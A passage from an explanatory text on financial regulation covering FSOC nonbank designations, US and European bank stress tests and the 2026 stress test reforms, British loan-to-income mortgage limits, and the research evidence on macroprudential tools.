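Lehman and AIG were not banks in the legal sense, so a surcharge on banks would not have covered them. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, place a nonbank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury secretary, must find that the firm's "material financial distress", or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability.

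In 2012 the council designated eight payment and clearing firms under another part of the Act, with little controversy, because it was obvious which services would stop if they failed. The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial that September, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. GE Capital was the easiest case to make because it relied heavily on short-term borrowing and had needed a government guarantee of its debt in 2008.

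The case for designating life insurers was harder to make because few of their debts fall due at short notice. The council argued that many customers could cash in their policies early if they lost confidence, which would force the insurer to sell bonds into a falling market. MetLife replied that penalties and taxes deter customers from cashing in early, and that state regulators can suspend withdrawals. Roy Woodall, the council's own insurance expert, voted against designating Prudential and MetLife because he thought its scenarios were unrealistic.

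MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington overturned its designation in *MetLife v. FSOC*. She relied largely on the council's 2012 guidance, which listed six factors to consider. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability concerned the harm a failure would cause, while leverage, liquidity and existing supervision concerned the firm's vulnerability to distress. But in MetLife's case the council assumed distress and examined only the consequences. An agency may change its policy if it says so and explains why, but the council denied that it had changed anything.

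She also faulted the council for not estimating the losses that MetLife's failure would cause other firms, although its guidance required a threat serious enough to damage the wider economy. Her other main objection was that the council had refused to consider MetLife's argument that designation would impose billions of dollars in costs and might even weaken the company. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court had held that an agency deciding whether a regulation was "appropriate" had to consider its cost. Dodd-Frank tells the council to weigh any other risk-related factors it deems appropriate, and Collyer thought the same reasoning applied.

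Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe, or that Dodd-Frank itself requires an estimate of how likely a firm is to fail. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

By then the other designations were ending too. GE Capital had sold most of its businesses and cut its assets by more than half, and the council released it in June 2016. This is the best evidence that designation can make a firm less dangerous, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance. The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. AIG had shrunk considerably since the crisis, but Prudential was about as large as before, and the council had mainly revised its view of how much damage Prudential's failure would do. Supervision had been slow to start. The Federal Reserve set its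 stricter standards for GE Capital only in July 2015 (Arnold & Porter, *Recent Releases on Systemic Risk*, 2015), and still had not finished capital rules for designated insurers when the council released the last of them.

### Guidance that changes with the administration

The council has since rewritten its designation guidance twice and proposed a third version.

| Guidance | Activities before firms? | Likelihood of distress? | Cost-benefit test? |
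|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No | Vulnerability was among the factors | No |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| March 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 proposal would restore much of the 2019 version, as ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) reported. The council would first try to address a risky activity wherever it occurs, and would designate a firm only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. According to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, the council would also tell the firm and its regulators what they could change to avoid designation, and give them time to make the changes. The proposal adds economic growth and economic security to the analysis of financial stability.

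The proposed guidance is not final. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting said that members would keep working on it after reviewing public comments. In September the council heard about household finances and bank supervision and approved its budget, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). The council had announced no final version by early December, so the 2023 guidance still applies, though the council has designated no firm under it.

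### Firms or activities, and how to weigh an unlikely failure

Supporters of regulating activities argue that designation distorts competition. MetLife would have faced rules that rivals selling the same annuities did not. Designation may also persuade creditors that the government will rescue the firm, and it misses dangers that arise when many smaller firms do the same thing. If a hundred investment funds all promise daily withdrawals from assets that take weeks to sell, a rule about withdrawals will help more than stricter supervision of the largest fund. The FSB has also moved towards regulating activities in insurance. It named nine systemically important insurers in 2013 but abandoned the list in 2022 in favour of monitoring activities across the sector.

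The argument for designation is that some dangers come from combining activities in one firm. AIG sold protection on mortgage securities and also lent out its insurers' bonds, investing the cash it received in more mortgage securities. Separate rules for each business might not have accounted for both needing cash at the same time. Requiring FSOC to try regulating activities first could also delay designation until it is too late. FSOC can place a firm under Federal Reserve supervision by designating it, but for activities it can only recommend rules to other regulators, who may refuse or lack the power to adopt them. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, cited an estimate in 2023 that designating a firm under the 2019 guidance could take six years.

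A cost-benefit test seems reasonable for a power that can cost a firm billions, but the result depends on the firm's chance of failure, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would cut the yearly chance of failure by two-fifths. If that chance is 0.5%, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year. If it is 0.05%, the benefit is $100 million. With costs of $300 million a year, designation is worthwhile only in the first case, and nobody can reliably tell the two probabilities apart for a firm that has never failed. The costs are easier to document, and the firm has a strong incentive to document them, so a strict test would tend to favour not designating.

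The same uncertainty affects the dispute over whether regulators should consider how likely a firm is to fail before designating it. Critics of the 2023 guidance fairly point out that almost any very large firm looks dangerous once a regulator assumes it has collapsed. But in 2006 AIG had an excellent credit rating, and most estimates of its chance of failing would have been tiny. An official finding that a firm was likely to fail could also cause a run on it.

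The Basel Committee does not consider how likely a bank is to fail when deciding whether to put it on the list, and the surcharge then makes every listed bank less likely to fail. This approach is easier to defend for banks because they all fund long-term assets with debt that lenders can withdraw quickly. Nonbanks differ much more from one another. The council could account for those differences by examining a firm's vulnerability without estimating the probability that it will fail, as its 2012 guidance had suggested. It would look at how much the firm borrows, how quickly its lenders and customers can leave, and what it would have to sell if they did. On those measures, GE Capital in 2008 was plainly more vulnerable than a life insurer whose customers pay a penalty to withdraw, although both were large enough to do serious damage.

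## Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Supervisors assume the recession and calculate the damage, so they don't have to estimate how likely a firm is to fail, the question that divided officials over designating nonbanks. They still have to decide how severe the recession should be and predict how it would affect each bank's loans and income.

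### From a scenario to a capital ratio

The Federal Reserve tests large American banks every year. In the scenario that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Statistical models use the scenario to estimate each bank's losses on each type of loan and its income over two years.

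Suppose the models predict that the example bank would lose 3% of its mortgages and 6% of its company loans.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equity at the start | 5.0 |
| Income over two years, before loan losses | +2.4 |
| Losses on 50 of mortgages | −1.5 |
| Losses on 40 of company loans | −2.4 |
| Equity at the end | 3.5 |

If risk-weighted assets stay at 65, the bank's capital ratio falls from 7.7% to 5.4%, which is above the 4.5% minimum, so the bank passes. If the models had predicted income of only 1.5, the ratio would have fallen to 4.0% and the bank would have failed with the same loans.

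Income matters just as much in the real test. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks in the 2026 exercise would lose more than $708 billion on loans in the scenario, but that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points. Higher interest income more than offset the increase in projected loan losses since the previous year. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and some must assume that their largest trading partner defaults.

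The scenario partly offsets the procyclicality of ordinary risk estimates by assuming a deeper recession when the economy is doing well and borrowers look safest. Unemployment has to peak at 10% or more, so it rises by at least 6 points if it starts at 4%, but may rise by less if it starts at 7%.

### The American test of 2009

Stress tests had a poor record before the crisis. In August 2008 the IMF completed an assessment of Iceland that cited stress tests as evidence of its banks' resilience, and the country's three big banks all collapsed that October. The United States then used a stress test in the middle of the crisis to persuade investors to trust its largest banks again.

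Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the 2009 stress test and later became a Federal Reserve governor, described it in the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025). Investors could not tell which banks held the worst mortgage assets, so they assumed the worst about all of them. Regulators estimated how 19 firms would fare in a recession deeper than forecasters expected. They projected losses of about $600 billion over 2009 and 2010, including loan losses equal to 9.1% of all loans, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in the 1930s. Ten firms needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. This was far less than the projected losses because banks also had earnings, reserves and existing capital to absorb them.

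The ten firms had six months to raise the capital. Nine raised it privately, and the car lender GMAC got it from the Treasury. The government had promised public capital to any firm that could not find private investors, using money that Congress had approved in 2008. This backstop made it easier for regulators to be candid, because announcing that a bank is short of capital may start a run if nobody can supply it.

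Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr calls the test "remarkably successful", but he helped to run it, and the recovery may have had other causes. The Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer were supporting the banks in several other ways, and bank shares had started rising in March. The scenario was also milder than it had seemed, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%. Still, the nine firms raised the capital, which most had been struggling to do before the test.

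### Why the European tests failed to reassure

In July 2010, a committee of European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government asked for an international rescue, largely because of losses at Irish banks.

The new European Banking Authority ran a second test in 2011. Eight of 90 banks failed, and the total shortfall was €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. Three months later the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it and break it up. Bankia, a large Spanish lender, also passed, and the Spanish government took it over in May 2012.

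Investors' greatest worry in these years was that a government such as Greece's would default. In 2010, European supervisors applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks planned to hold most of their government bonds to maturity. Assuming a default would have contradicted the official policy that no euro-area government would default. The American regulators had concentrated on mortgages, the assets that investors feared most. In December 2011, the European authority valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9%, and found a shortfall of €115 billion.

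Publishing more data did not solve the problem. The 2011 test included about 3,000 figures for each bank, among them its government bonds by country, far more than the Americans had published in 2009. Analysts used the figures to run harsher tests of their own. But the European authority depended on banks' own models and on national supervisors to check them, and several governments could not afford to cover a large capital shortfall if anyone found one.

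Ireland tried again in March 2011. It hired the investment firm BlackRock to estimate the losses, and told four banks to raise €24 billion. By then the country's rescue programme had set money aside for its banks, and investors took this result more seriously. With only one case, it is impossible to tell whether the money or the outside experts made the difference, but the outcome fits Barr's view that the backstop was a large part of the American success.

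Dexia also relied on short-term borrowing, which lenders stopped renewing before the bank failed. The collapse of Bear Stearns had already shown that a capital test gives little warning of a run, and better assumptions about bonds would not have changed that.

### How the test became a capital requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a permanent requirement, and from 2011 the Federal Reserve also reviewed large banks' capital plans each year. It could stop a bank from raising its dividend if the bank's projected capital was too low or its planning was poor. In 2014 it rejected Citigroup's plan because of weaknesses in how the bank projected losses and income, although Citigroup's capital stayed above the minimum in the test.

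Banks complained that they could not predict these judgments and that the test was separate from their ordinary capital requirements. In 2020 the Federal Reserve responded with the stress capital buffer, which turns each bank's result into a number:

stress capital buffer = (CET1 ratio at the start − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + one year of planned dividends

Every term is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer cannot be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 12% to 9.2% in the scenario, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4%. The bank must hold this on top of the 4.5% minimum, for a total of 7.9%, plus a surcharge if it is a G-SIB. If it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its buffer requires $9 billion more equity than the floor would. For a bank with the same dividends whose ratio fell by only 1.2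 points, the formula would give 1.8%, so the 2.5% floor would apply.

A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses, as with the countercyclical buffer. The Federal Reserve no longer rejects a bank's plan because of poor planning, and instead deals with those weaknesses through ordinary supervision. Barr thinks in retrospect that this change made the test less valuable, because supervisors could take fewer of each bank's particular circumstances into account.

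Large American banks' common equity has risen from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more since the crisis. Barr partly credits the stress test, but Basel III and the G-SIB surcharges arrived in the same years, so the increase does not show how much the test contributed.

### Testing one bank or the whole system

A stress test of 32 banks mostly examines each bank separately. Each faces the same recession, but nobody calculates how the other 31 would be affected if one stopped lending or sold its bonds. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Governor Barr acknowledged that the American test leaves out this kind of contagion and argued that supervisors should compensate by choosing cautious assumptions elsewhere.

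Plans that work for each firm alone may not work for all of them together. Suppose two investment funds each need 10 in cash when prices fall, and each plans to borrow it from the same bank through repo. If the bank will lend only 12 in total, the funds must sell assets to raise the other 8. A test of either fund alone would not reveal this shortfall.

The Bank of England examined such interactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from 2023 to 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank described a sudden fall in markets and asked each firm what it would do. It then worked out how the firms' combined actions would affect prices and the supply of credit, and asked the firms how they would respond to those worse conditions.

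Some funds were counting on more repo borrowing than banks were willing to provide. The sterling corporate bond market came under severe strain because many firms planned to sell and few planned to buy. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had built larger cash reserves after that market's 2022 crisis. The results depend on firms knowing how they would behave in a panic and reporting it honestly. Firms had less reason to distort their answers because the exercise had no pass mark or capital requirement attached. It took about a year and a half.

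A single recession scenario can miss other dangers, such as the rising interest rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank, though the bank was not yet subject to the tests when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve has partly addressed this problem with extra scenarios covering stagflation and the failure of large nonbank trading partners, but these scenarios do not affect capital requirements.

### What investors and borrowers noticed

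If stress tests produce new information, share prices should move when supervisors publish the results. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that before the 2009 test results were published, investors had already worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. When a bank's shortfall was larger than they had expected, its shares fell relative to those of other banks. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found that later American results also moved prices and increased trading, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt.

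Stress test results may become less useful as the test becomes routine. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that a bank's projected losses in 2013 were an excellent guide to its projected losses in 2014. This is partly reassuring, since a bank's loans do not change much in a year. But it also means that banks could anticipate much of the result and adjust to it, even though the models were still largely secret.

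The tests have also affected lending. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that the tested banks lent less, particularly to risky borrowers, which is partly what regulators intended. Kristle Cortés and colleagues studied loans to small businesses, which have fewer lenders to choose from. The banks most affected by the tests raised interest rates where they had branches and withdrew from risky areas where they had none. Smaller banks took over much of this business, and total lending did not fall. As with the G-SIB surcharges, some of the risk may have moved to other lenders.

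### Should banks see the models?

Once the test set a legal requirement, banks had a stronger case for seeing how it worked. Their required capital could change by billions of dollars because of calculations they could not check or formally comment on. Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer fell from above 6% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2025, which is hard to explain by changes in the bank alone. In December 2024, banking trade groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for comment, as American agencies normally do with regulations.

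Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of this. In *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Volkova quotes her complaint about "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. The last point is slightly overstated, because the Federal Reserve had reduced Goldman's buffer in 2024 after the bank asked it to reconsider. In a statement supporting disclosure, the Federal Reserve (2025) added that public comments would help the Board improve its models.

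Barr replied that the Federal Reserve already published a good deal about its methods and had expanded this disclosure in 2019. He compared full disclosure to giving students the exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the test. These "macro hedges" reduced the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. If banks had the full models, they could also find loans whose risk the Federal Reserve underestimates and make more of them.

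If many banks did this, they would end up with the same assets. They might also neglect their own risk models in favour of the Federal Reserve's, a danger Barr calls "model monoculture". It is a version of the endogenous risk that Danielsson and Shin described.

A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, answered that examiners can watch for suspicious changes in banks' portfolios. Supervisors did eventually stop the macro hedges, which supports that answer, but the hedges had already lowered some banks' projected losses. The episode also shows that keeping models secret does not prevent gaming, since banks only needed to guess that the scenario would be a deep recession.

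Keeping the regulator's model secret can also do harm. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams modelled a bank that does not know how its regulator will judge a risky investment. The bank avoids some investments that would have exploited mistakes in the regulator's model, but also some that would have benefited society. Whether the regulator should reveal the model depends on which effect matters more, and nobody has measured that for the American test.

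Barr's best historical evidence concerns Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator published its stress test in full in 2001 and wrote the model into a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates, even as mortgages became much riskier, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took control of them in 2008. A published model can be kept up to date, but every change takes longer when the public must first have a chance to comment. Barr also expects the comments to favor lower loss estimates, because banks will object when a model overstates their losses and stay silent when it understates them.

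### The rules of September 2026

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models. In February 2026, it froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so it could correct the models before using them to set new requirements. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this left requirements at "outdated levels". All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in that year's test, but the results did not change how much capital any of them had to hold.

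The Federal Reserve Board approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). One rule requires the Federal Reserve to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. It also settles the models for the 2027 test. Banks with large trading businesses will face a harder test in one respect, because it will include two market shocks each year and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

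The other rule averages each bank's two latest results, starting in 2028. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 2.8 points in one test and 2.0 in the next, with dividends of 0.6 in both years. Previously, its buffer would have dropped from 3.4% to 2.6%, but averaging makes it 3.0%. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, the Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Averaging does halve these swings when results vary at random. But when a bank has become riskier, averaging delays half of the increase in its buffer by a year.

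Barr cast the only vote against the rules and warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks. The Federal Reserve expects no material effect on total capital requirements. The disagreement goes back to the models the Federal Reserve proposed in 2025. Barr calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, equivalent to $115 billion of capital. Under the proposal, lower projections of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because some of the income projections relied on the industry's own estimates, which banks have a reason to make more optimistic.

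One proposal would separate the stress test from capital requirements. Banks would face a fixed buffer, higher for those with large trading businesses, and supervisors could change the scenarios and models without publishing them first. This would remove most of the reward for gaming the test, as well as the legal argument for disclosure. But it would also make requirements less sensitive to each bank's risks, and that sensitivity is the main advantage of the stress capital buffer. Someone would also still have to choose the size of the fixed buffer.

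*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banking groups told a federal court on 3 December that they were dropping their lawsuit. If banks learn to game the published models, the Federal Reserve cannot make those models secret again. It can replace them, but it will have to ask for comments on any material change, including from the banks that benefit from the old models.

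## Limits on borrowers and the cross-country evidence

Surcharges, buffers and stress tests all work through banks' capital, so they affect a household only if its bank changes prices or lends less. Limits on borrowers apply to the loan itself. Suppose a household earning £50,000 a year wants to buy a £300,000 house with a £60,000 deposit. It would borrow the other £240,000 over 30 years at 5% interest. The table shows three ratios that regulators can limit, with an illustrative limit for each.

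| Ratio | How to calculate it | This household | Limit | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value | Loan ÷ price of the house | 80% | 90% | £270,000 |
| Loan-to-income | Loan ÷ yearly income | 4.8 | 4.5 | £225,000 |
| Debt-service | Yearly payments ÷ yearly income | 31% | 30% | About £233,000 |

If all three limits applied, the household would have to find another £15,000 or buy a cheaper house.

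A loan-to-value limit mainly protects the lender, which can sell the house if the household stops paying. It does less to restrain a boom, because it loosens as prices rise. If the price goes up to £360,000, a 90% limit allows a loan of £324,000, although the household's income hasn't risen. The loan-to-income limit still allows only £225,000. A debt-service limit is based on what the household can afford each month, but it loosens when interest rates fall. At 3% it would allow about £296,000. Lenders can also get around it by lengthening the loan. A 40-year mortgage at 5% could reach about £259,000.

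Popoyan (2016), in *Macroprudential Policy*, classifies borrower limits as tools that act on the demand for credit, whereas capital rules act on the supply. Capital rules have a much weaker effect on any one loan. A 1% buffer like Switzerland's would raise mortgage rates by about 0.035 percentage points, costing this household about £84 a year. Most households would pay that and borrow anyway. But a strict limit also turns away people who would have repaid, especially those whose families cannot help with a deposit.

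### The British limit on large mortgages

Britain's limit allows exceptions. In June 2014 the FPC asked regulators to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times income to 15% of each lender's new mortgages, according to the Bank of England's *High loan to income lending* (2026). A lender with room under its limit could still lend the £240,000 to the household described above. The FPC worried that households with large debts would cut their spending sharply after a shock and deepen a recession, which can happen even if they keep paying their mortgages.

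The FPC also wanted lenders to check that borrowers could still pay if interest rates rose by 3 percentage points. At a rate of 8%, the household's payments would take 42% of its income. The FPC withdrew this test in 2022 because it judged that the loan-to-income limit restrained total debt more.

José-Luis Peydró and colleagues used British mortgage records to compare lenders close to the 15% limit with lenders well below it. The constrained lenders made fewer large loans and charged more for them. Competitors made up for much of the lost lending, but not to people on low incomes, who ended up with less credit. House prices grew more slowly in areas where constrained lenders did most of their business. After the Brexit referendum, low-income borrowers in those areas defaulted less. The limit therefore seems to have worked roughly as intended, but much of the burden fell on poorer buyers.

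The market as a whole stayed well below the 15% limit. According to the Bank of England (2026), lenders subject to the limit make about 850,000 new mortgages a year, and an average of 76,000 of these, or about 9%, are large relative to income. Some lenders had little interest in such loans, and others stopped short of 15% to avoid accidentally breaking the rule. In July 2025 the FPC recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the whole market did not. Regulators also exempted more small lenders by raising the lending threshold for the limit to £150 million (TLT, *PRA & FCA raise high LTI lending cap to £150M*).

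The permanent rules took effect on 28 October 2026, according to Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026). Regulators now calculate the market-wide share every quarter and publish it, according to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026). If the share gets too high, they can ask lenders above 15% to reduce their shares gradually. In the consultation's example, these lenders would remove a fifth of their excess each quarter, so a lender at 25% would go to 23% and then 21.4%. Lenders would not have to withdraw existing offers, so the market-wide share could keep rising for some time after regulators acted.

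Lending at high multiples of income grew quickly after the 2025 decision. *영국도 젊은층 '영끌' 주택 구입 급증* (장, 2026) reports that first-time buyers took out 45,800 loans of at least 4.5 times income in 2025, 66% more than the year before. Loans above 5.5 times income rose tenfold, to 4,628. The FCA's *Commentary on Mortgage lending statistics Q2 2026* (2026) reports that mortgages above 90% of the home's value made up 8.4% of lending in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since 2008.

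The government wants the FPC to go further. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the chancellor asked it to consider how the loan-to-income rules could better support home ownership. The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold* reported that the FPC was examining a threshold of five times income. The household with the £240,000 loan would then no longer count towards the limit. A month later, the Bank of England warned that higher interest rates and living costs were leaving some households less able to withstand further shocks.

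### What the whole toolkit does to credit

In *The use and effectiveness of macroprudential policies*, Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) used an IMF survey of 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. They counted how many of 12 macroprudential tools each country had in force each year and tested whether credit grew more slowly when the count was higher. Credit growth was generally slower, particularly for households, but the effect was weaker in countries with more developed and open financial systems. An earlier version of the paper (2015) also reports that the tools worked less well in busts.

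Counting the tools a country uses is a crude way to measure its macroprudential policy. Malz (2019), in *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts*, compares it to measuring regulation by the number of pages in the rulebook. A loan-to-value limit of 95% counts as much as one of 60%, and countries may differ in which rules they call macroprudential.

The IMF has since built a more detailed database, which Zohair Alam and colleagues introduced in 2019. It records, from 1990 onwards, when 134 countries tightened or loosened each kind of tool and the level of their loan-to-value limits. Alam and colleagues found that limits on loans slowed household credit and, to a lesser extent, consumption. Large cuts in loan-to-value limits had less effect per percentage point than small ones.

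Estimates of the effect's size differ widely. Kenneth Kuttner and Ilhyock Shim studied 57 countries over three decades and found that a typical tightening of debt-service limits slowed housing credit by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points over the following year. They found no clear effect on house prices. Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Shim estimated that lowering the maximum loan-to-value ratio by 10 percentage points reduced output by 1.1% over four years, about as much as a quarter-point rise in interest rates. The estimate was imprecise, and the effect appeared only in emerging economies.

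A 2020 meta-analysis by Juliana Araujo and colleagues at the IMF combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, the tools reduced credit, while their effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. Tightening had a larger effect than loosening, which is discouraging because regulators are supposed to loosen these tools to help in a downturn.

Simona Malovaná and colleagues later examined studies of borrower limits and found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals were less likely to publish results showing no effect. After correcting for this, they estimated that introducing or tightening a limit lowered annual credit growth by only about 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would not end a boom in which credit is growing by 12% a year. But the estimate is an average over mild and strict limits, so a strict limit could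 have a larger effect.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Authorities usually tighten when credit is already growing fast, so a simple comparison between countries can make a useful tool look harmful. Suppose credit is growing by 12% a year in one country and 6% in its neighbour. The first country tightens, and growth slows to 9% when it would otherwise have risen to 14%. The tool has lowered growth by 5 percentage points, but credit is still growing faster there than in the neighbour, which did not tighten. The evidence can also overstate a tool's effect. Booms eventually end on their own, so if an authority tightens just before the peak, the tool appears to have caused a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

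Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this bias. Richter and colleagues used officials' stated reasons to separate decisions aimed at output or inflation from the rest. Both they and Alam's team also estimated how likely each authority was to tighten, given conditions at the time, and gave more weight to decisions that those conditions did not predict. The bias remains if officials acted on information the researchers lacked, such as confidential information about their banks. Studies of individual loans, like those from Spain and Switzerland, identify causes more convincingly but reveal little about total lending.

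### Borrowing that moves elsewhere

A tool may also reduce bank lending more than it reduces total debt. Cerutti and his co-authors found that countries using more tools also borrowed more from abroad, which suggests that some borrowers were avoiding the rules. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek measured this leakage in Britain between 1998 and 2007, when the regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank. Banks with higher requirements lent less, but British branches of foreign banks, which did not have to meet them, lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction. Janko Cizel and colleagues found a similar shift from banks to nonbank lenders across countries, especially in advanced economies.

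Borrower limits can be harder to get around than rules that cover only banks, because regulators can apply them to anyone who offers mortgages. Britain's rules, for example, also cover nonbank lenders. But banks may still take risks elsewhere. After Ireland limited mortgages relative to income and house value in 2015, Viral Acharya and colleagues found that Irish banks shifted mortgage lending towards richer borrowers and cheaper areas, which slowed house price growth in the most overheated markets. The affected banks also bought riskier securities and took more risk in lending to companies.

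### Fewer crises?

Slower credit growth matters mainly because big credit booms often precede crises. Showing directly that the tools prevent crises is much harder. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year, and a good set of tools halves it. If 25 countries use the tools for ten years and 25 do not, the first group should have about five crises and the second about ten. Even if the tools did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Crises also cluster, as they did in 2008, so the 50 countries provide much less evidence than 50 independent cases would.

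Mohamed Belkhir and colleagues attempted the calculation with data from more than 100 countries from 2000 to 2017. They found that the tools directly reduced the risk of banking crises by more than they raised it by slowing growth. The result is encouraging, but most of the crises in those years were part of the same global episode. Countries that use the tools may also have more capable supervisors, who would have prevented some crises without the tools.

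Malz adds that smoothing the credit cycle and preventing crises are different aims. A tool might moderate ordinary swings in credit but do little to prevent a rare crisis.

### Would much more equity do better?

Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that banks should fund 20–30% of their assets with equity. Most macroprudential tools require officials to identify a boom, rank banks by importance or imagine the next recession, but equity absorbs losses from any cause, including ones nobody foresaw. If the example bank had 25 of equity and a target ratio of 25%, it would have to sell assets worth only 3 after a loss of 1, instead of 19.

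Bankers reply that equity is expensive. Suppose shareholders want a 15% return and debt costs 3%. A bank with 5% equity then pays 3.6% on average for its funds. If it moved to 25% equity and shareholders still wanted 15%, the average would rise to 6%, and borrowers would pay much of the difference. Admati and Hellwig answer that shareholders demand 15% because a bank with so little equity is risky. With five times as much equity, each share carries far less risk. If the required return fell to 5.4%, the average cost would stay at 3.6%. Debt's remaining cost advantage comes largely from tax breaks and expected rescues, which benefit banks at taxpayers' expense.

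David Miles and colleagues at the Bank of England estimated that a bit less than half of this offset happens in practice. On that estimate, holding much more equity would have a real cost for banks, but far less than bankers claim. Admati and Hellwig would also let banks build up equity by keeping profits instead of paying dividends, which avoids a sudden cut in lending.

Their case is strong against relying on finely adjusted capital requirements but weaker against borrower limits, because a bank with plenty of equity can survive a housing crash while its customers still cut spending to repay debts. Very high capital requirements for banks would also give borrowers and lenders more reason to move to firms the rules don't cover.

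Malz, a former official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also thinks banks have too little capital, but he puts more of the blame on government guarantees. He argues that regulators add tools to restrain the borrowing the guarantees encourage, and that those tools require detailed knowledge regulators do not have. He would first make banks safer and end the guarantees, then see which tools were still necessary.

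No government can credibly promise to let every large bank fail in a panic. Malz acknowledges that macroprudential tools appeal to some economists who, by his account, trust markets more than most supporters do. They see the tools as a second-best answer to guarantees that will probably remain. His argument gives regulators good reason to prefer simple capital requirements to complicated ones, but it does not show that they should wait for the guarantees to end before limiting mortgages.

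Jon Danielsson's objection would apply even without the guarantees. In *The Illusion of Control* (2022), he applies the idea of endogenous risk to regulation, arguing that people respond to controls by taking risks where the authorities are not looking. With Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, he studied share prices and banking crises in 60 countries over up to two centuries. Long periods of low volatility tended to come before crises, because people borrowed more when the world seemed safe. A regulator who calms markets may therefore encourage the borrowing that causes the next crisis.

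A loan-to-income limit is less exposed to this problem than a buffer tied to estimated risk, because it does not loosen when everyone feels safe. But the Irish banks' move into riskier securities showed that it is still exposed. Danielsson's remedy is to encourage different kinds of financial firms, so that they do not all react to a shock in the same way. Britain's new mortgage rules allow a little more variety by letting lenders choose different shares of loans that are large relative to income, but the lenders that make the most of these loans will also have the most indebted customers.

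## Who decides: the FSOC, the Financial Policy Committee and the ESRB

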